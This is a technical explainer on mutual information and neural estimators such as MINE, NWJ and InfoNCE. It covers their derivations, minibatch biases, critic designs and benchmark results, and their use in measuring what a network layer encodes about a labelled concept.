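# Neural estimators of mutual information and whether they can measure what a representation encodes

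## What mutual information says about a representation and a concept

Mutual information measures how strongly two random variables depend on each other. It is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Neuroscientists use it to study how nerve cells carry signals, and biologists use it to infer which genes regulate one another. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have also trained neural networks to estimate it. Some have used these estimators to try to measure what other neural networks' internal activity contains.

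In that application the two variables are a representation and a concept. A neural network turns an input X, such as an image or a sentence, into a series of vectors, one for each layer. The representation, Z, is the vector at a chosen layer. A concept, C, is a property of the input that people can label, such as which digit an image shows or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The mutual information between them, I(Z;C), is zero exactly when Z and C are independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero even when they are dependent. For example, if Z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and C is the square of Z, their correlation is zero although Z determines C completely. Their mutual information is 0.637 nats, the full entropy of C.

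### Entropy, conditional entropy and the density ratio

The definition starts from entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. For a concept whose value c has probability p(c),

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(C|Z) is the uncertainty about C that remains for someone who has seen Z: take the entropy of C among the inputs that share one value of Z, then average over the values of Z. Mutual information is the difference,

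I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z).

An equivalent form matters more for estimation. Call a pair (z, c) a joint pair if both members come from the same input, and a shuffled pair if the representation comes from one input and the label from another, drawn independently. Shuffling keeps the overall frequencies of z and of c and destroys any connection between them. The density ratio of a pair is how much more probable it is among joint pairs than among shuffled ones:

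r(z,c) = p(z,c) / (p(z) p(c)).

Mutual information is the average of log r(z,c) over joint pairs. This equals H(C) − H(C|Z), because r(z,c) is also p(c|z)/p(c), the factor by which seeing z changes the probability of c. Its logarithm is log p(c|z) − log p(c), and the two terms average to −H(C|Z) and H(C). Mutual information is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the shuffled distribution Q to the joint distribution P, which is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) builds the best-known neural estimator, MINE, from the divergence form.

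A small case shows both calculations. Let C be a fair bit, and let Z be a faulty copy of it that shows the right value with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Before seeing Z, an observer has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about C. Afterwards C is a nine-to-one bet whichever value Z shows, so 0.325 nats remain, and I(Z;C) = 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The density ratio leads to the same number:

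| Pair (z, c) | Probability among joint pairs | Probability among shuffled pairs | Density ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.588 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1.609 |

Nine in ten joint pairs contribute 0.588 and one in ten contributes −1.609, so the mutual information, which is their average, is 0.368. That is only 53% of the entropy of C, even though someone who guesses C from Z is right 90% of the time.

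### Processing, invertible changes and the ceiling

No operation on Z alone can raise I(Z;C). This is the data-processing inequality, and the reason is simple: anyone who holds Z can carry out the operation themselves, so its result cannot reveal more about C than Z already did. Copy the noisy bit a second time with the same fault rate, for instance, and the new copy disagrees with C on 18% of inputs; the information drops from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. In a network where each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, I(Z;C) can therefore stay level or fall with depth but never rise, and no layer can hold more about C than the input did. (The inequality applies to whole layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the vector at one word's position can gain information from the vectors at other positions.)

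An invertible change of Z does not change I(Z;C). The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare derive this by applying the data-processing inequality to both the change and its reversal. Neither step can add information, so neither can lose any. The invariance also follows from the density ratio, because stretching the space of Z rescales the joint density and the density of Z by the same factor, which cancels. I(Z;C) therefore does not depend on the scale of the activations or the choice of axes, which is convenient because both are largely arbitrary results of training. The drawback is that I(Z;C) is the same for a layer that stores the digit class in one clean coordinate and a layer that stores it in a badly tangled but reversible form.

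Finally, if C is discrete, I(Z;C) cannot exceed H(C), because the uncertainty about C that remains once Z is known cannot be negative. For ten equally common classes, the upper bound is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, or about 3.3 bits, and it is lower if some classes are more common than others. The bound holds however many dimensions Z has. Mutual information with a labelled concept therefore has a known range, and an estimate of 3 nats for a ten-class label must be wrong.

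### Information about the concept, information about the input, and use

Papers on neural networks often also use "mutual information" for I(X;Z), the mutual information between the representation and the whole input. This measures how far Z narrows down which input the network received. The two quantities differ if we extend the noisy-bit example so that the input consists of C and a second, independent fair bit B, and the layer stores the faulty copy of C next to a perfect copy of B. Then I(Z;C) is still 0.368 nats, while I(X;Z) is 0.368 + 0.693 = 1.061 nats.

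The gap between I(Z;C) and I(X;Z) can be far wider for real inputs. A layer that keeps only the class of a digit image and a layer that keeps the entire image both reach the ceiling of 2.30 nats about the class, although the second holds far more information about the image. The number of classes does not limit I(X;Z), which is often infinite for continuous inputs in a network without randomness. A finding about one of these quantities does not carry over to the other, except through the inequality I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;Z), which holds whenever Z depends on C only through X.

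Z can encode C even if the model doesn't use C. Suppose that the later layers of the two-bit model read only the faulty copy of C in Z. The layer then encodes B perfectly, with I(Z;B) at its maximum of 0.693 nats, but flipping B inside the layer would never change an output. Mutual information depends only on how often values of Z and C occur together. Testing whether the model uses a concept requires changing the representation and observing the output, and such experiments have found that a model can encode a concept without using it.

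Co-occurrence also doesn't establish which property Z copies. In the noisy-bit example, I(Z;C) would be the same 0.368 nats if Z were a perfect copy of another property that agreed with C on nine inputs in ten. A researcher would need further evidence to say that the layer represents C rather than that other property.

### Why bins and nearest neighbours struggle

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice, a researcher has to estimate I(Z;C) from a finite set of inputs, with one activation vector and one label for each. Counting how often each vector occurs with each label would work if Z took only a few values. But an activation vector often contains hundreds of real numbers, and the same vector hardly ever occurs twice.

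The oldest remedy is to divide the range of Z into bins, treat all values in a bin as equal, and count samples. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) identifies two sources of error in this method. Bins of finite width only approximate the true integral, and the observed frequencies only approximate the probabilities. Wide bins hide real dependence, while narrow bins contain too few points to estimate the probabilities well.

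Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, showed how bin size affects the estimate when the label is discrete and the variable is continuous, as is usual in interpretability. If every point is in one bin, the estimate is zero. The estimate equals the full entropy H(C) when each bin holds one point, whatever the true mutual information is, because each bin then contains a single label and appears to determine it perfectly. Some bin size in between gives the right answer, but Ross found no way to locate it from simple statistics of the data. On two artificial data sets of 10,000 points each, with the same proportions of labels, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one and about 600 for the other.

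In high dimensions, binning approaches the extreme of one point per bin. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that an accurate estimate needs many more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of coordinates, A is the range of each coordinate and a is the width of the finest detail in the density. Even two bins per coordinate give 2^512, or about 10^154, cells for a layer of 512 units. Almost every activation vector is then alone in its cell, and the binned estimate of I(Z;C) is near the ceiling even if the layer holds no information about the concept.

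Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid a fixed grid. Kraskov and colleagues take each data point, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of both variables, and count how many points lie within that distance in each variable separately. If the variables are independent, points close in one need not be close in the other, so the separate counts are large and the terms of the formula cancel to zero. If the variables are strongly dependent, points close in one are also close in the other, so the counts shrink towards k and the estimate rises.

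Ross adapted the idea to labels, and his version can be read as a density ratio. For a point labelled red, the estimator finds the third-nearest red neighbour, then counts how many points of any colour lie at least as near. If there are six, red makes up about half of the neighbourhood. The estimator compares that local share with the share of red in the whole data set, takes the logarithm with small-sample corrections, and averages over all points. In Ross's tests it was far more accurate than binning, unless the bin size happened to be well chosen. But the continuous variable in those tests was a single number, whereas a layer's activations consist of many numbers.

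Both neighbour methods assume that the density is roughly constant across the region extending to the k-th neighbour. This assumption fails when strong dependence squeezes the points into a thin strip within that region. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) shows that, for two single-number variables, the number of samples that Kraskov's estimator needs grows at least in proportion to e^I, where I is the true mutual information in nats. For a ten-class concept, e^I is at most ten, so this requirement is mild. High dimension is a bigger problem, because with hundreds of coordinates even the nearest neighbour tends to be far away, and the density can vary a great deal over that distance.

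Abdelaleem and colleagues tested Kraskov's estimator on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors generated from ten hidden variables. The true mutual information was 4 bits, but the estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. Neither raising the sample from 256 to 16,384 pairs nor extrapolating to unlimited data eliminated the underestimate.

The number of dimensions alone does not determine how accurate an estimator is, however. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, trained an image network to turn photographs into short vectors. They paired the vectors so that the two in each pair shared only the class of the photograph, with true mutual information from 0 to 2.3 nats. On 16-dimensional vectors, Kraskov's estimator was never off by more than 0.01 nats, but the error of another neighbour-based estimator equalled the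 true value at every level. On 512-dimensional vectors, neither finished within the time limit, while MINE finished with an error of at most 0.05 nats.

Neural estimators were meant to handle high-dimensional variables, where older estimators struggle. In the original tests by Belghazi and colleagues, on correlated Gaussian variables, MINE and Kraskov's neighbour-based estimator both matched the exact answer when each variable was a single number, and MINE was clearly closer when each had twenty dimensions. In low dimensions, Foresti and colleagues found that neighbour-based estimators were more accurate than MINE and similar neural estimators, and needed much less computation. A neural network is attractive in high dimensions because it doesn't need a grid or assume that density is constant within a neighbourhood. If training succeeds, it can learn which few of the hundreds of directions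 matter for the density ratio.

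## How a statistics network is trained to estimate mutual information

The density ratio of a real layer has no known formula, but joint and shuffled pairs are easy to sample, so a neural estimator trains a network T on samples of both. This statistics network, or critic, assigns a numerical score to each pair (z, c). Training raises the scores of joint pairs and lowers those of shuffled pairs, so a pair ends up with a high score if it is much more common among joint pairs than among shuffled ones. If Z and C are independent, joint and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and no scoring rule can separate them. An inequality from probability theory converts the scores into an estimate of mutual information in nats.

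### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published the inequality decades before neural estimators existed, in work on Markov processes. For any T whose averages are finite,

I(Z;C) ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)].

E_joint is the average over joint pairs and E_shuffled the average over shuffled pairs. The quantity E_shuffled[exp(T)] is the partition term.

The proof, as Belghazi and colleagues give it, takes a few lines. Start from the shuffled distribution Q, multiply the probability of every pair by exp(T), and divide by the partition term so that the probabilities again add up to one. The result is a new distribution G, with

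log(G/Q) = T − log E_shuffled[exp(T)].

The average of this over joint pairs is the right-hand side of the bound. Mutual information is the average of log(P/Q) over the same pairs, where P is the joint distribution. Subtracting the bound from the mutual information leaves the average of log(P/G) over joint pairs, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the mutual information.

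The shortfall therefore measures how far the distribution implied by T is from the true joint distribution. It is zero only when G equals P, which happens when exp(T) divided by the partition term is the density ratio. So the best T is the log density ratio plus any constant. The constant has no effect because adding k to every score raises both E_joint[T] and the log of the partition term by k.

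For the noisy bit, the best T scores ln 1.8 = 0.588 on agreement and ln 0.2 = −1.609 on disagreement, which averages 0.368 over joint pairs. Half of the shuffled pairs agree, so the partition term is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, its logarithm is zero, and the bound equals the full 0.368 nats. A cruder T that scores +0.5 on agreement and −0.5 on disagreement averages 0.4 over joint pairs. Its partition term is 1.128, with logarithm 0.120, so the bound is 0.280 nats. The missing 0.088 nats is the divergence between P and G, since the cruder scores imply that the copy is right 73% of the time rather than the actual 90%.

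When the layer encodes a concept perfectly, no finite T is optimal. With ten equally common classes, the density ratio is 10 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The estimate loses little accuracy as a result, since a T that scores right labels just 5 higher than wrong ones already gives 2.24 of the 2.30 nats.

### MINE step by step

MINE makes T a neural network and searches for the weights that maximise the bound. Applied to a layer and a concept, the algorithm goes as follows:

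1. Draw a minibatch of b inputs, run the model under study on them, and record the layer's activation vector and the label for each. These are b joint pairs. The model itself stays frozen.
2. Permute the labels within the batch to get b shuffled pairs.
3. Score all 2b pairs with the same network T.
4. Take the mean score of the joint pairs and subtract the logarithm of the mean of exp(T) over the shuffled pairs.
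5. Adjust the weights of T slightly in the direction that raises this value, then return to step 1 until it stops rising.

When the permutation in step 2 pairs a vector with a label from a different, independently drawn input, the pair follows the shuffled distribution exactly, as *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) notes in using the same bound on gene expression. But a random permutation leaves one example, on average, with its own label, so Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, use permutations that move every example.

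The shuffled pairs should still include those that happen to have the right label, because the definition of mutual information includes them. With ten equal classes, one shuffled pair in ten has the right label. Without these pairs, the joint and shuffled pairs of a perfectly encoded concept would never overlap, and the estimate could grow without limit.

The noisy bit illustrates step 5. If T scores agreement t and disagreement −t, training has only one number to adjust. The bound is then 0.8t − log cosh t, and its slope is 0.8 − tanh t. At t = 0 the bound is zero and the slope is 0.8, so training increases t. At t = 0.5 the bound is 0.280 and the slope is 0.34. The slope reaches zero at t = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the bound is 0.368. The final scores, 1.10 and −1.10, are higher than ln 1.8 and ln 0.2 by the same amount, 0.51, which is the free constant.

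In a real network, the slope has the same two parts. One raises the scores of joint pairs, and the other lowers the scores of shuffled pairs. The second part weights each shuffled pair by exp(T), so training pushes hardest on the shuffled pairs that the network currently scores highly, as if they were joint pairs.

The estimate also depends on which examples are used to compute it. Belghazi and colleagues define it as the maximum of the bound over a fixed sample. With limited data, a flexible T can memorise which vector came with which label, and the estimate then rises above the true mutual information. The usual remedy is to evaluate the trained T on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Many early tests generated a fresh batch at every step. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that this avoids overfitting and makes the estimators look better than they would on a real dataset.

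### Minibatch bias and the moving average

The Donsker-Varadhan inequality holds for exact averages, but a minibatch gives only noisy estimates of them. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the log of the true average. MINE subtracts this log, so for any fixed T its estimate is, on average, higher than the value exact averages would give.

For the noisy bit with the best T, exp(T) is either 1.8 or 0.2. With only two independent shuffled pairs, the estimated partition term is 1.8, 1.0 or 0.2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Its logarithm averages −0.255 instead of zero, so the estimate averages 0.623 nats, while the true value is 0.368. The average estimate falls to 0.404 with ten shuffled pairs and 0.371 with a hundred. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that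 a MINE estimate computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information, because an imperfect T lowers the estimate while sampling noise in the partition term raises it on average.

Taking the logarithm within each minibatch and then averaging the results reduces the scatter of the estimate but leaves the upward bias of a single batch. *On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) describes this procedure for the log partition term. Pooling the exponentials from all batches and taking one logarithm at the end would reduce both the scatter and the bias.

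The training gradient has a related problem. For the log of the partition term, the exact gradient is

E_shuffled[exp(T) ∇T] / E_shuffled[exp(T)],

where ∇T is the direction in weight space that raises the score. A minibatch replaces the numerator and the denominator with averages over the same few pairs, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. In the one-number critic for the noisy bit, a single shuffled pair per batch makes exp(T) cancel altogether. The slope then averages 0.8 at every t, and training would increase t for ever. With two shuffled pairs the average slope is 0.8 − 0.5 tanh t, which never falls below 0.3, so training still has no stopping point. With ten, the average slope at the correct answer is 0.036 when it should be zero, a small overshoot.

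Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with an exponential moving average. At each step, this average moves a small fraction of the way towards the current batch's mean of exp(T). Because it draws on many batches, it is much less noisy than a single batch's mean and depends only weakly on the pairs in the current numerator. If the average were exact, even one shuffled pair per step would give the right gradient on average, but it lags because it contains scores from earlier versions of T. A small learning rate keeps the lag small, and the bias can then be made as small as desired. Belghazi and colleagues found that the change improved MINE's performance across their experiments.

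Poole and colleagues later gave the moving average a firmer justification. For any positive number a, log x ≤ x/a + log a − 1, with equality at a = x. Applying this to the partition term gives a looser bound,

I(Z;C) ≥ E_joint[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T)]/a − log a + 1.

In this bound, the partition term is not inside a logarithm, so minibatch averages give unbiased estimates of both the bound and its gradient. If a is the moving average, the gradient is the same as the one used in MINE. MINE's corrected training is therefore exact ascent on a valid bound, although the estimate reported afterward is the Donsker-Varadhan value. Poole and colleagues suggest reporting the looser bound instead, since its average over samples does stay below the true mutual information.

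Another way to avoid the problem is to train T as an ordinary classifier. Mukherjee and colleagues label joint pairs 1 and shuffled pairs 0, then train a network to predict the label with the standard cross-entropy loss, whose minibatch gradients are unbiased. With equal numbers of each kind, the predicted odds that a pair is joint estimate its density ratio. For the noisy bit, an ideal classifier gives an agreeing pair a 64.3% chance of being joint, so the odds are 0.643/0.357, or 1.8. They then use the logarithms of the odds in place of T in the Donsker-Varadhan bound. They developed this method because they found MINE very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate, and prone to diverge in high dimensions.

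### The NWJ bound and InfoNCE

Setting a to the constant e in the looser bound gives an objective named NWJ after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan:

I(Z;C) ≥ E_joint[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T − 1)].

Belghazi and colleagues call the version of their estimator that uses the NWJ bound MINE-f. Song and Ermon (2019) note in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that because both terms of the bound are plain averages, the minibatch estimate is unbiased and training needs no moving average. However, adding a constant to T now changes the bound's value. The best T is the log density ratio plus 1, and for any other T the NWJ value is at most the Donsker-Varadhan value.

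The NWJ bound can be much lower than the Donsker-Varadhan bound for the same scores. With scores of ±0.5 on the noisy bit, the NWJ bound is 0.4 − 1.128/e = −0.015 nats. The scores rank the pairs correctly, but the bound, though valid, is useless because mutual information is never negative. Adding 0.88 to both scores raises the NWJ value to 0.280 nats, the same as Donsker-Varadhan. A network trained on NWJ therefore has to learn that offset as well as the density ratio.

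The free constant in the Donsker-Varadhan bound also causes a practical problem, because it lets the two terms of MINE's estimate drift in parallel during training. *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization* (Choi and Lee, 2020) demonstrates this with a variable that takes N equally likely values, paired with itself. The mutual information is log N, as for a layer that encodes a label perfectly. With batches of 100, MINE's two terms kept drifting even after its estimate settled, while NWJ did not drift. With batches of 32, both estimates diverged, and the NWJ scores exploded. Choi and Lee attribute the divergence to pairs that occur only in the shuffled set, because training lowers their scores each time they appear and never raises them.

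InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), turns the task into multiple choice. For each vector z_i in a batch of K examples, T scores all K labels in the batch, and the objective compares the score of the true partner with the rest:

I(Z;C) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σ_i log ( exp T(z_i,c_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp T(z_i,c_j)) ) ].

The InfoNCE estimate is log K minus the cross-entropy loss for picking the right partner from K candidates. This loss is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log K.

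Abdelaleem and colleagues explain how InfoNCE relates to MINE. Mutual information is also the divergence between the labels' distribution given z and their overall distribution, averaged over values of Z. MINE applies the Donsker-Varadhan formula once, with one partition term for all pairs, while InfoNCE applies it to each z separately, each with its own partition term.

The original derivation of the InfoNCE bound relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues proved the bound without it. They start from NWJ and let the critic depend on the whole batch, scoring each pair as 1 + log(exp(T)/m), where m is the mean of exp(T) over the K candidates. By symmetry, exp(T)/m averages exactly 1 over shuffled candidates, which cancels the added 1 and leaves InfoNCE. InfoNCE estimates vary much less than those of MINE or NWJ because the noisy average of exponentials drops out.

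The price is a systematic underestimate with small batches, as the noisy bit shows:

| Objective | Best T | Value with the best T | Value with T = ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker-Varadhan | log density ratio + any constant | 0.368 | 0.280 |
| NWJ | log density ratio + 1 | 0.368 | −0.015 |
| InfoNCE, K = 10 | log density ratio + any function of z | 0.335 | 0.253 |

These values assume exact averages. With K = 2, the best T would give InfoNCE only 0.184 nats. InfoNCE also leaves more of T undetermined, since adding any function of z to all the scores for that z does not change the InfoNCE value. A critic trained this way ranks the labels for each vector correctly but need not give the density ratio. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE should not count as a valid estimator of mutual information.

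### Critics that see the pair and critics that embed each side

The design of T affects the estimates, though not the bounds. MINE uses a joint critic, which concatenates z and c and feeds them into one network. InfoNCE originally used a separable critic, in which one network turns z into a vector, another turns c into a vector of the same length, and the score is their inner product. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that either design works with any of the objectives.

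A joint critic can combine features of z and c at every layer, but it has to process each pair separately. MINE as published scores one shuffled partner per example, which takes 2N passes through the network for a batch of N. Scoring every pairing in the batch takes N² passes. A separable critic needs only 2N passes for all N² pairings, because it embeds each item once and then scores pairs with inner products, which take little compute. Poole and colleagues compared the two designs on 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, with and without a nonlinear distortion. Joint critics gave better and less variable estimates under NWJ, while the design made less difference to InfoNCE.

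For a concept with few labels, most of this trade-off disappears. A network that takes z as input and returns one score per label can represent any T(z, c). It is also separable, because the embedding of z is the list of scores and the embedding of c is a vector that selects one of them. One pass per input scores every label, and the average of exp(T) over labels becomes a short sum weighted by the label frequencies. This critic has the same architecture as a classifier that predicts the concept from the layer.

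A critic can also be too simple to detect any dependence. A linear network on the concatenated pair can only give scores of the form u(z) + v(c). With such scores, the Donsker-Varadhan bound is never above zero, however strong the dependence, because no term in the score depends on z and c jointly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their classifier on two correlated Gaussian variables. If the classifier is linear, it predicts 50% for every pair, and the estimate is zero even when the correlation is close to 1.

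### The consistency theorem and its assumptions

Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE is strongly consistent. This means that for any margin of error, there is a statistics network whose estimate stays within that margin of the true mutual information, with probability one, once the sample is large enough. They first showed that a large enough network can approximate the log density ratio so well that the maximum of the bound over its weights is close to the true mutual information. They then showed that, for a fixed network, the sample averages converge to the true averages uniformly over all weights, so the maximum on the sample approaches the maximum under the true averages.

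The theorem assumes that the data and the weights each lie in a bounded region and that both distributions have densities. Bounded activations and weights are mild requirements in practice. A label such as digit class has no density in the required sense, so the theorem does not cover a layer paired with a concept. The argument needs little change, though, as long as every combination of vector and label has some chance of occurring.

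A more serious assumption is that training finds the best possible weights. Foss and Lamperski (2025), in *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds*, stress that this problem is non-convex for a deep network and that gradient ascent is not guaranteed to solve it. The theorem establishes that good weights exist and that enough data would identify them, but a particular training run may not find them. The theorem also doesn't specify how many samples are enough. A companion theorem does, but its proof bounds exp(T) as though it were no larger than T.

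Foss and Lamperski close the optimisation gap for a restricted network. They fix the weights of a single hidden layer at random and train only the output weights, which makes the problem convex, and they keep a running average of the partition term, much as MINE does. With high probability, the error then shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3), for m hidden units and n training steps with one fresh sample each, so halving the n^(−1/3) term takes eight times as many steps. The constants can grow exponentially with a measure of how rough the log density ratio is, which is usually unknown. In tests on two- and five-dimensional distributions, the method was generally less accurate than the estimator in scikit-learn, a standard software library. There is still no such proof for the deep critics that most people use instead of this restricted network.

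### MINE's first experiments

The original accuracy tests used pairs of Gaussian vectors in which each coordinate of one correlates with the matching coordinate of the other. For correlation ρ and d coordinates, the true mutual information is −(d/2) log(1 − ρ²), so the error is easy to measure. MINE matched Kraskov's nearest-neighbour estimator when each vector had one coordinate, and was more accurate than both that estimator and MINE-f when each had twenty.

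This is evidence that a trained critic handles many dimensions better, but the test problem is easy. The log density ratio of correlated Gaussians is a quadratic function of the coordinates, and the correlation matrix alone is enough to calculate the mutual information exactly. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore treat this calculation, a linear method, as a minimum standard, and complain that few evaluations include it. Gaussian variables are also continuous, unlike a concept, which has a handful of discrete values.

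Most of the paper's other experiments used MINE to train models. An image generator trained with a MINE term produced all 1,000 combinations in a dataset of stacked digits, as did a competing method, PacGAN, while a standard generator produced 99. A digit classifier trained with a MINE penalty on I(X;Z), the information that the representation keeps about the input, had an error rate of 1.01%, compared with 1.13% for an earlier method with the same aim. Nobody knew the true mutual information in these cases, so the results cannot show that MINE measured it correctly. Song and Ermon suspect that such successes may have little to do with optimising mutual information.

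The remaining accuracy test concerned nonlinear relationships. Belghazi and colleagues drew a two-dimensional X uniformly between −1 and 1 and set Y = f(X) + noise, where f was x, x³ or sin x. They report that the estimates depended on the amount of noise and not on f, and say that mutual information guarantees this. It doesn't in this set-up, because f is applied before the noise is added. Cubing moves most values of X closer to zero without shrinking the noise, so the noise obscures more of the signal. The true mutual information is about 0.9 nats per coordinate lower for x³ than for x when the noise is weak, and less than half as large when the noise is strong, so estimates that were the same for all three functions would have been wrong.

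A sound test transforms a variable after the noise has been added. Poole and colleagues did this with the 20-dimensional Gaussians, mixing the coordinates of one variable with a random matrix and cubing the results. Both operations are invertible, so they don't change the mutual information. The estimates still fell, even after tuning of the network, learning rate and batch size. At a true value of 2 nats, NWJ went from 1.6 to 1.5 and InfoNCE from 1.9 to 1.7. At 10 nats, NWJ went from 8.0 to 6.9 and InfoNCE from 6.0 to 4.8. Two layers that hold the same information about a concept can therefore get different estimates if one stores it in a form that is harder for the critic to learn.

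## The case for measuring representations with neural estimators

The argument for neural estimators is that a flexible critic misses less information than a linear classifier does, works for concepts that are not simple labels, and needs no assumption about how the activations are distributed. The results also share one scale, so researchers can compare layers and models of different sizes. A critic can still miss information that a layer stores in an awkward form, but every other practical test has the same limitation.

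### What a trained critic adds

The common test for a concept is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on a layer's activations, but it can completely miss information that is present. Suppose two coordinates of Z are each +1 or −1 at random, and C records whether they match. Z determines C, so I(Z;C) is 0.693 nats. But each coordinate alone is independent of C, so logistic regression can do no better than predict 50% for every input. A critic with one hidden layer can learn the interaction between the coordinates and recover nearly all of the information.

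Trained encoders show a milder version of the problem. In *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) introduced Deep InfoMax, which trains an image encoder without labels by maximising an estimate of the mutual information between the image and its representation. They argued that linear separability is a poor proxy for information about class labels, because a representation can hold that information in entangled form. Their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, support this. A linear classifier reached 44.9% accuracy on the 64-number output of an encoder called BiGAN and 39.6% on that of a variational autoencoder. A classifier with one hidden layer of 200 units reversed the order, reaching 52.5% for BiGAN and 54.6% for the autoencoder. A nonlinear classifier was enough to expose the difference,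 so this example does not show that measuring mutual information is necessary.

The advantage is clearer when the concept is a set of continuous numbers. Suppose a layer encodes how far a robot arm moves sideways but not in which direction, and left and right are equally likely. The average movement is then zero for every activation vector, so a regression trained on squared error predicts zero every time, as if the layer encoded nothing about the movement. A critic can still learn that certain vectors occur with large movements in either direction.

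MINE does not assume the shape of any distribution, but some other estimators must do so to handle continuous concepts. *MVP-LAM* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used one of these, the Barber-Agakov estimator, alongside MINE. This estimator trains a network to predict the distribution of the concept from the representation. *MVP-LAM* assumed this distribution was Gaussian with the same spread for every input, which cannot represent an arm that moves left or right but never stays in between. It also approximated the concept's overall entropy with a Gaussian. If that Gaussian fits poorly, the estimate rises and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information.

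Finally, nats mean the same thing for every concept and layer, but accuracy does not. An accuracy of 90% is impressive for ten equally common classes but uninformative for a label that applies to 90% of inputs, since always guessing the common answer achieves it while providing zero nats of information about the label. A label's entropy H(C) is also the most information a representation can carry about it, so an estimate can be compared with that maximum.

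### The procedure for a concept

Lee and colleagues describe their protocol in detail, for robot actions as the concept. Applied to any layer and concept, it goes as follows:

1. Freeze the model, run it on labelled inputs, and store each activation vector with its label.
2. Split these pairs into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train T on the training pairs, and use the validation pairs to decide when to stop.
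4. Compute the bound on the test pairs. Lee and colleagues average the partition term over several shuffles of each minibatch to reduce its variance.
5. Shuffle the test pairs and compute the bound again, which should make the estimate drop.
6. Repeat with different random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation.
7. Do the same for every other layer or model in the comparison, with the same critic design and the same inputs.

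Training the critic takes modest compute. Lee and colleagues used a four-layer network with 1,024 hidden units and trained it for 8,000 steps on batches of 1,024 pairs.

### Value, ranking and presence

How much an error in the estimate matters depends on the conclusion. A claim that a layer holds 1.8 of the 2.3 nats in a digit label requires an accurate value. A claim that layer 8 holds more information about the digit than layer 4 requires only that the estimates rank the two layers correctly, and a claim that a layer holds some information about the digit requires only that the mutual information exceed zero.

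A lower bound is best suited to showing that information is present. If the averages are exact and the bound is 0.2 nats, the true value is at least 0.2 nats, however badly T was trained. With a finite sample, the estimate must also be higher than noise alone would produce. It is much harder to show that information is absent, since a low estimate may only mean that T failed to learn.

An error that affects all the candidates equally, such as making every estimate 30% too low, doesn't change their ranking. But comparing two lower bounds alone doesn't establish which true value is larger, because one layer may be harder for the critic to learn than another, as in Poole and colleagues' test with an invertible transformation.

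### Scores for image encoders

Deep InfoMax was an early paper to use MINE to score trained encoders. Hjelm and colleagues froze seven encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and estimated how much information each encoder's 64-number output held about the input image. They also trained a decoder to rebuild the image from each representation and measured how similar the result was to the original.

| Encoder | Linear accuracy on classes | Similarity of rebuilt image | MINE estimate |
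|---|---|---|---|
| Deep InfoMax, local and global | 18.6% | 0.53 | 101.65 |
| Variational autoencoder | 39.6% | 0.72 | 93.02 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 37.8% | 0.67 | 87.48 |
| Deep InfoMax, global | 29.1% | 0.49 | 49.63 |
| Deep InfoMax, local | 49.6% | 0.37 | 45.09 |
| BiGAN | 44.9% | 0.46 | 37.69 |
| Noise As Targets | 39.6% | 0.29 | 6.04 |

The encoder with the highest MINE estimate had the lowest linear accuracy. This does not settle the argument about linear separability, because MINE estimates I(X;Z), while linear accuracy measures how well a linear classifier predicts the class from Z.

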